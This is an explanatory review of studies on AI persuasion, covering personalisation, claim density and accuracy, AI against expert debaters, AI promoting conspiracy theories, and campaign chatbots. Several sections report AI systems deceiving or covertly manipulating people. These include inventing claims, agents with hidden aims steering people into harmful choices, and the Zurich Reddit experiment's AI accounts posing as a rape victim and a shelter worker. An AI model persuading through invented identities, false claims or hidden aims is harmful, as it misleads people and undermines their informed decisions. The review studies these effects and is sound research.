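The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. Some models received the participant's first rating and their written reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations paired with this information and nine further details, such as age and political party. In the third method, a second AI system used all this data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

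On average, personal data added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5 percent. None of the methods for using this data added more than 1 point in any experiment, and other changes to the AI had larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Data about the person | 0.4 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
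| Reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

At every turn, the persuader drafts at least 12 replies, uses a reward model to predict how far each would shift the listener's opinion, and sends the one with the largest predicted shift. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the gap between them came from post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training on a large body of text.

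Two of the instructions that depended heavily on understanding the listener made the model less persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. One was to present its case in terms of the listener's moral values. The other was to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks people about their experiences and listens without judging them.

This is strong evidence that an AI doesn't need information about someone before it starts talking to them. It is weaker evidence that the AI needs no model of its target at all, because it can still build one from what the person writes.

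### More claims, and less accurate ones

The most successful of the eight instructions told models to use facts and evidence. It raised their information density, the number of checkable factual claims they made in a conversation. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the others.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasiveness. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. They did not vary the number of claims directly, so something else that changed with the instructions or the training may explain part of the association.

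Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. An automated check rated 81 percent of all claims accurate, but instructing the models to use facts cut the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78 percent to 62 percent, and GPT-4.5's from 70 percent to 56 percent in one of the experiments. The researchers estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

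The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may run short of true ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

If AI persuades mainly by giving people a lot of information, it should beat people with long experience reading an audience, and it should lose its lead when it has to write as slowly as they do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both predictions in their study of expert humans, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

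The experts had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation each, and could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The AI models had instructions to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
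|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their past conversations. Afterwards, they made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could be due to chance.

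The researchers also tested the AI with slower, shorter replies. It normally replied almost at once with about 290 words. In this version, it waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, much like a debater. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. The true difference is unlikely to be more than about 1.7 points either way.

If the AI had won through insight into its listeners, it would presumably have kept some of its lead when messages were short, because choosing a sentence well doesn't make it longer. This test is imperfect, since short messages leave less room for tailoring. But the human persuaders' results also suggest that the AI's lead didn't come from insight. In 71 percent of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and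 these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters so much. They suggest that a persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to hit on an argument that suits the listener. In that case, making many claims would substitute for a model of the target. Suppose one claim in ten would move a particular person. A persuader who knows the person well needs only one claim, while one who knows nothing about them has a 72 percent chance of making at least one such claim in 12 attempts and a 98 percent chance in 37.

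Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Getting people to act

The same study tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

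The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, but giving people many facts may not be what makes them act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight instructions tested, the one to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. An instruction that let the model choose among all the techniques during the conversation raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

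The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but they produced signatures mostly among people who already did. A campaign that wants signatures therefore has a good reason to find out who already agrees with it. Knowing this is a very simple model of the target, and it helps the campaign choose whom to contact even if it does little to improve what the AI says.

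### Studies in which personal data seemed to help

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people held short timed debates against GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

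With these facts, GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds than an ordinary human opponent of bringing people closer to its side. Without them, its odds were 22 percent higher, which could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the facts.

But the 81 percent combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of GPT-4 itself. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but that result came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) estimate that the data raised the odds by 49 percent, with a plausible range from a 3 percent reduction to a 128 percent increase. The experiment was too small to tell whether personal data helped a great deal or not at all.

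Some evidence supports matching messages to personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports four studies in which ChatGPT tailored messages to traits such as personality, political orientation and moral values. The messages influenced people's attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. In earlier work, political advertisements matched to personality also had a small advantage.

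*Sensed but Not Told* used the most intrusive kind of data, which came from wearable sensors. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. They moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with these data and in 12 of 46 without them. However, whenever the chatbot received the data, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions may also have contributed. One way to test this would be to keep the instructions but give the chatbot someone else's data.

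Other experiments found no benefit, or even a disadvantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that tailoring political messages to people's demographics didn't help in their own experiment, though they expected that better models or methods might change this.

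In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), tailoring made an AI less persuasive. The researchers asked 407 people about a fictional flood-barrier project, and an AI assistant then argued against the experts' advice. Some people received explanations that openly referred to their job, studies or hobbies. The assistant with a neutral tone and no tailoring was the most persuasive. Every version used the same arguments, so the experiment tested only whether it helps to tailor the presentation of an argument to a particular person. A persuader with a real model of its target could also choose different arguments.

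### Why the results differ

Message length may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, and the chatbot with the heart-rate data could write at most two per reply. Choosing the right point matters much more when a persuader has room for only one than when it can make 37 claims.

Donation appeals partly fit this idea. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested appeals of up to 280 characters, tailored to age, gender, politics and religion. Tailoring helped in one of their two experiments. In the other, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse, so a persuader with bad data about its target may do better with no data. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring even for single messages.

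Some evidence for personalisation also comes from comparisons made after the fact. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion, in which everyone received personalised answers and personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalisation, and there was no significant difference between the groups.

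Perhaps the most important factor is how much the data add to what the person will say anyway. Someone who objects to a congestion charge because they drive to work at night will probably say so in their first message, and a chatbot can then answer the objection without having known about it beforehand. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, describes a client who complained that protests block traffic. The model inferred that practical points would work better than principles and changed its argument. This is a chosen example, so it shows that a model can adapt but not how much adapting helps.

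In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Some of that gain may come from adapting to the listener, though a conversation also has room for more claims. If "target model" includes whatever a chatbot learns about the listener during a conversation, most chatbots have one, but that model need not be adversarial.

### Persuading people without understanding them

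*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether an AI has to understand the person it persuades. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, but the target knows only some.

For example, a persuader might want a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target values fast technological development and safety, and currently prefers C. The persuader can get the target to choose A by revealing that A speeds up development and C reduces safety. But if the persuader reveals everything, the target will choose B. So the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, and then disclose only the facts that lead the target to choose A.

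The targets were a program that responded only to relevant facts, people playing a role with assigned values, or people with their own values. In half the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model and human persuaders succeeded.

| Persuader and target | Target's views hidden | Target's views shown |
|---|---|---|
| o3, program | 6% | 65% |
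| Humans, program | 29% | 22% |
| o3, people playing a role | 51% | 66% |
| Humans, people playing a role | 34% | 35% |
| o3, people with their own values | 43% | 94% |
| Humans, people with their own values | 37% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to work out the target's views for itself. Yet it persuaded real people about half the time under the same conditions, even though it asked them, on average, less than one question per game about what they knew or wanted. It mostly gave them a lot of information. People were also more cooperative than the program, since they volunteered what they cared about and some of them accepted a proposal that suited both sides. In the role-playing games, they almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information, so o3 wasn't just exploiting their mistakes.

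The rise from 43 to 94 percent is the best evidence for the original prediction. When o3 could see people's views on the exact question at issue, it persuaded nearly all of them. But those percentages come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. The game is also designed to reward knowledge of the target, because the persuader has to hide particular facts. In an ordinary political argument, a persuader can usually mention every point in favour of its position.

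A model of the target therefore seems helpful for some tasks but unnecessary for strong persuasion in general. Future systems may use personal data better than the systems studied did, but AI has already beaten champion debaters by supplying more information.

### When the AI argues for something false

Information-heavy persuasion is a problem for listeners who plan to ignore the source and judge the arguments on their merits, because that plan works only if AI can make a better case for true claims than for false ones.

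In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated check rated about 91 percent of the theories as false. The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the AI argued, on a scale from 0 to 100.

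| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

These changes were measured from before to after the conversation, with no neutral conversation for comparison, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change after a neutral chat.

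Without the instruction to be accurate, the models were about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and found the two versions of the AI about equally unbiased. In the contest with human experts, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

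This supports the refusal claim's premise that finding a skilled source convincing is weak evidence that it is right.

Very large changes of mind may be more informative. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, and 7 percent did when it argued for it. If both kinds of conversation were equally common, about 70 percent of people who moved that far would have moved away from the theory. But average belief started at about 55, which left more room to fall than to rise, so the scale may explain some of this difference.

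Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting the theories by roughly two thirds but barely changed its success at refuting them. Part of the drop occurred because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of these conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent of the standard model's. It could still mislead people with true statements, for instance by describing real government secrets without mentioning that they were unconnected to the theory.

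Accuracy mattered more here than in the *Science* experiments, where making things up didn't help. A persuader can argue for most political policies without false claims because some true facts support them, but fewer true facts support a false conspiracy theory.

Developers can build a similar restraint into their models. When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points on average. The other three recent models mostly followed the instructions.

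A listener usually can't see whether an AI has been instructed to be accurate. Even if it has, the listener should ask what it has left out, as Milgrom's buyer does. Hearing the other side helps more than listening more carefully. In the first experiment, after an AI had promoted a theory to people, an AI told them in a second conversation that they had been misled and corrected the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. Outside an experiment, people would have to look for such a correction themselves.

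## Whether a strong AI persuader needs to hide its purpose

AI systems can persuade strangers without studying them first, which counts against half of the concealment claim. The other half is that a capable persuader has to work covertly. Suppose a hotel chain runs a chatbot on a travel website to fill its rooms. The chain could hide:

- the chatbot's identity, by calling it Sophie and giving it a photograph of a woman;
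- its purpose, by presenting it as a neutral travel guide;
- its tactics, such as telling light sleepers that rival hotels are noisy.

The chain could hide one of these and admit the others, so evidence about one kind of hiding may not apply to another. Researchers also have to compare the same persuader in hidden and open form to measure the effect of hiding, and some well-known studies of covert AI persuasion don't make that comparison.

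### Passing as human

Experiments have given mixed results on whether an AI is more persuasive when it poses as a person. In an experiment by Ballot and colleagues, posing as human roughly doubled the AI's effect on vaccine sceptics. Boissin and colleagues tested something similar on a wider range of beliefs and detected no difference.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI was less persuasive when it posed as human. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against whatever view they started with. Some were led to believe they were talking to a chatbot, and others to another participant. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued less and moved further towards its view.

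In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in its code. They apparently saw little point in arguing with something that would never change its position, and people who don't argue back are easier to persuade.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports a similar pattern for written messages. People were more open to opposing political arguments when they believed an AI had written them, and felt less hostile towards the other side. Being open to an argument isn't the same as accepting it, but we would expect the opposite result if people shut out an AI as soon as they recognised it.

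The difference in topic may explain some of the disagreement. Few people feel threatened by a chatbot's opinion on morning exercise, but the vaccine sceptics felt threatened by the AI. Whatever the reason, an operator can't count on gaining influence by hiding that its chatbot is an AI.

### The experiment on Reddit

Hiding an AI's identity does let it invent personal experiences. Researchers at the University of Zurich used this tactic in an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted comments from more than 30 accounts without telling anyone that an AI had written them.

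For each post, the researchers' system drafted 16 replies, used a language model to pick the best, and posted it after a random delay. For some comments, another model first predicted the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

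None of the users had agreed to take part. The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university told Engadget that the researchers had decided not to publish their results (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*).

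A draft had already circulated. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports the draft's finding that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers measured this by counting the awards users give to comments that change their minds.

The awards are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was. They don't measure how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted, and people on this forum have asked for someone to argue with them. Human members also choose which posts to answer, so their audiences may have been harder or easier to persuade than the AI's.

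The study is even weaker evidence for the concealment claim, because none of its comments were labelled as AI, so it can't compare labelled comments with unlabelled ones. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. But the forum bans bots, so moderators would presumably have removed labelled comments before anyone could test whether they persuaded people.

The experiment also didn't hide that its replies were meant to persuade, since anyone who answers a post on r/changemyview is expected to try to change the poster's mind. If the AI did persuade many users, they knew that someone was trying to persuade them, although they mistook the AI for a person.

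In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the user | 93% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 75% |
| Conceding a point or partly agreeing | 73% |
| Appealing to personal experience | 65% |
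| Referring to a group or identity, such as a religion or profession | 46% |
| Using a vivid case as evidence of how common something is | 44% |
| Claiming an identity for the commenter | 43% |

The appeals to personal experience are the most relevant to concealment. Readers have good reason to give a shelter worker's account some weight, because she knows things that other people don't. But a language model has never worked in a shelter or served on a jury, so if the comments were classified correctly, about two thirds of them relied on experiences that nobody had. Labeling the comments as AI-written would have made most of these claims of experience worthless. An AI that argues from published research has less to gain from posing as a person.

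The table gives little information about how closely the AI tailored its comments to each user. One comment counted as referring to identity because it mentioned "American tourists" in an argument about Europe and the United States. Jaidka and Ahmed also describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but they found it in 24 percent of comments, and four other biases were more common.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI disagreed more and cited more outside sources than people on the forum usually do, but they took the human figures from other studies, not from the same discussions. They didn't test whether any of the AI's tactics earned more awards, and the released data don't show which comments came from the version of the AI that had personal information. So the data can be used to describe what language models wrote when researchers had them argue under false identities, but not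 to estimate how much the false identities helped.

### Hidden aims with and without psychological tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people a series of hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying far more than one needed or, for the emotional problems, blaming oneself.

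People rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, and then rated them again. One agent tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option. A third had the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Agent | Purchases: switched to harmful | Purchases: switched to best | Emotional: switched to harmful | Emotional: switched to best |
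|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in purchases (35.8 percent with the helpful agent and 62.3 percent with the agent that had a hidden aim), but the pattern is the same.

Adding the tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched, but it may have made the agent's hidden aim easier to notice. Sabour and colleagues did not ask people whether the agent had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned signs of one anyway. In the purchase decisions, 13 percent did so when the agent had only a hidden aim, compared with 29 percent when it also had the tactics. With about 40 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. In the emotional decisions, the shares were 8 and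 10 percent.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to lead people into harmful decisions. But all the agents with a harmful aim hid it, so comparing them with the helpful agent shows the effect of having the aim but not the effect of hiding it. An agent that admitted its aim might have done much worse, or it might have done about as well as one that hid it, as the bank's chatbot did in the experiment on index funds. The decisions were also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by following bad advice.

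Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only when this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so hiding a persuasive aim does not automatically violate it.

### How much influence survives an open purpose

Hiding a purpose can make persuasion more effective. In the 1962 smoking experiment, students changed their views more when they thought they were overhearing the speakers. But a strong AI persuader would need to hide its purpose only if being open about it removed nearly all of its influence, and in experiments with AI, open persuaders usually keep at least half.

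Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions in political conversations cut persuasion by about half. The strongest accusation of bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested cut it by 28 percent (plausible range 16 to 40 percent). In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced sales of sponsored books more than openly labelling them did.

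In one experiment, an AI persuaded people about as well when its purpose was disclosed as when it wasn't. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. They told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another 131 as a debate. Neither group's belief in the theories fell detectably less than that of 333 people who received no such notice.

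These groups were too small for a conclusive result. The researchers had calculated that slightly larger groups would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent drop in the AI's effect. They would probably have noticed a drop as large as the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, but could easily have missed a drop of 25 percent.

The notice also gave people less reason for suspicion than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's did, because it didn't reveal any instructions to take a particular side. An AI may try to change someone's mind about a conspiracy theory because the theory is false.

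Costello and colleagues also tested an AI that they told to inform people, with relevant facts and counterarguments, but not to persuade them. This did not detectably weaken its effect either. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the effect shrank substantially. A persuader with good evidence may therefore have little need to hide its purpose, since it can honestly present itself as a source of information and still change people's minds.

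A persuader arguing for something false, by contrast, may need to hide that its facts are invented or carefully selected, but it can still openly admit which side it is on. Juries listen to barristers even though barristers openly argue for one side and select facts to support it.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, and a hidden persuader might do better by working slowly over several weeks. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. He randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

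- a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. In the congestion charge example, they would be about 1 and 9 points.

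The stealth effect is too small to estimate precisely. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would give a range from slightly below zero to about 0.12 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow it. Even 0.12 is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

This is strong evidence that one realistic kind of stealth campaign achieves little, but much weaker evidence that people resist hidden arguments. The two groups also differed in how much persuasion they received, because the stealth chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, and many people may use a chatbot for eight weeks without mentioning economic policy.

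For example, suppose only 1 user in 10 raised the topic, and those who did moved by 0.36 standard deviations, as people did in the open conversation. The average shift over all users would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found, and hidden arguments would be as persuasive as open ones but much rarer. The average would be about the same if half of the users had raised the topic and each of them had moved by only about 0.07, but then hidden arguments would be far weaker than open ones.

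Timing may also have favoured the open conversation. It came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade before the final measurement than the effect of an argument read in the first week.

Still, one disadvantage of hiding is having to wait for the topic to come up. A chatbot that brought up economic policy whenever someone asked for a recipe would soon make people suspicious. An open persuader can start with its topic and stay on it, which gives it time to make far more claims.

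### When hiding is worth it

Kalla assigned people to the open conversation, an advantage it would lack outside an experiment. He argues that such experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation. That is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on how many people would agree to one, which random assignment can't measure.

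His figures do show how many would have to agree. A campaign's influence depends on two quantities:

average shift over the whole audience = share of people who take part × average shift among those who do

If everyone who agreed to an open conversation moved by 0.36 standard deviations and nobody else moved, an open campaign would match Kalla's stealth campaign once about 9 percent of people agreed. If openness halved the effect, as revealing the chatbot's instructions did in the political experiment, the open campaign would need about 19 percent to agree, so it would still have a larger average effect if four in five people refused. Those who agree might be easier to persuade than average, because they are curious, or harder, because they enjoy an argument.

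This comparison favours openness partly because the stealth chatbot achieved so little. A hidden persuader could do much better where its subject comes up constantly, as products do on a shopping website. If it reached everyone and an open version had half its effect on each person, the open version would have at most half the total effect, and less with every person who refused to engage. Hiding would then be more effective, though still not strictly necessary.

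Hidden persuaders also risk exposure. The Zurich researchers ran their experiment for four months on a forum where people argue for fun, and it became public only after they contacted the moderators themselves, which suggests that careful hiding can last for a while. But Reddit banned the accounts after the disclosure, and a company with a brand to protect would have had much more to lose than a team of anonymous researchers.

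Some persuaders have to hide their purpose because of what they want from people, however skilled they are. A fraudster who announced that he wanted his victim's savings would persuade almost nobody. An AI system that he used for the fraud would have to hide its purpose too.

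## Whether people choose to engage with persuasive AI

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Political campaigns have to find people who will do it unpaid, and in 2026 only about 1–2% of the voters they texted replied. We would expect low reply rates if people refused to engage with highly persuasive AI, but people ignore most political messages, whoever sends them.

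### What it costs to start a conversation

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided political persuasion into two steps. People first *receive* a message, by coming across it and giving it some attention, and then they *accept* or reject it. Even a very convincing message can't persuade someone who deletes it without reading it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a persuasive chatbot would cost a campaign. Two experiments with 10,417 people measured acceptance of a chatbot's arguments. In one, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher worked equally well. In the other experiment, which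 covered three issues, a newer chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

To estimate the cost of reception, the researchers bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They assumed that 5 in 100 conversations would win a lasting supporter, as in the experiment on college fees, so the cost per persuaded voter is 20 times the cost per conversation.

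| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

An earlier version of the paper put the cost of standard campaigning at $100 per persuaded voter. The published version keeps that figure and puts the cost for chatbots at $48 to $75, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

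The $100 estimate depends heavily on how much of the experimental effect would remain on YouTube, since people pay less attention to advertisements at home than in an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, which would cost $100. With the median answer, a persuaded voter would cost about $7. The researchers didn't make a similar reduction for the chatbot, although the transcripts suggested that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than the experiment's participants. So these estimates don't show that chatbots are cheaper.

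The number of people who accepted the invitation is more informative. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two. If those 73 conversations were as persuasive as those in the experiment, the average shift across everyone who saw the advertisement was about 0.04 percentage points, slightly less than the effect Chen and colleagues assumed for a video.

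### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 elections

Several American campaigns have since tried chatbots on real voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but hoped that a chatbot would help voters feel heard.

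Few voters replied to such systems. In one campaign, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded, according to the CBS report cited in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. The message came from a self-described virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record, so recipients could tell it was an AI and probably guess its side. Just over 10,000 people replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* gives figures from Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting.

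| Invitation | Number sent or seen | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 1.2% sent a message |
| Texts before the Wisconsin election | 1.1 million people | about 0.9% replied |
| Campaign in the CBS report | not given | 1.7% replied |
| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million texts | about 1% led to a conversation |

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. The rate per text could be lower because the firm texts some people repeatedly, or because it doesn't count every reply as a conversation. A firm that sells these systems has a reason to quote flattering figures.

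Long conversations are even rarer. Santalucia said 10 to 20 percent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. In the campaign Tadepalli describes, 10 to 20 percent of those who responded stayed for an hour or more, which is 2 or 3 in every 1,000 targeted voters. An open campaign would need about 9 percent of people to take part to match even the tiny effect of Kalla's stealth chatbot, and texting strangers draws in far fewer.

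Reply rates leave out people who read a text but never answer it. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterm elections, according to research that Northeastern University describes. But reminding people to vote is easier than changing their minds.

Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion has not carried over from experiments to real life. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms, yet the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This polling error is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and watching an AI-generated video is different from talking to a chatbot. Chatbots also reached too few people to visibly affect the vote totals. If 1.7 percent of voters talked to one and it won over 5 percent of them, the result would change by less than 0.1 percentage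 points.

Low engagement explains the missing effect better than unpersuasive chatbots do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

Covert campaigns still have to get people to engage with them. Tadepalli notes that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

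### Refusal or indifference

Someone may ignore a campaign's chatbot because she fears it will talk her into something, or because she is busy, bored by politics or tired of texts. Only the first reason would support the claim that rational audiences refuse to engage with highly persuasive AI.

Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that she sometimes gets five political texts a day and feels "super, super annoyed" by them. She also complained that she couldn't tell who was behind them, even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information. Her distrust is about who is sending the message rather than how skilled the sender is.

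Many people who don't reply to campaign texts may not know that they would be talking to an AI. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone answers. But in California and North Dakota, campaigns must disclose in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant.

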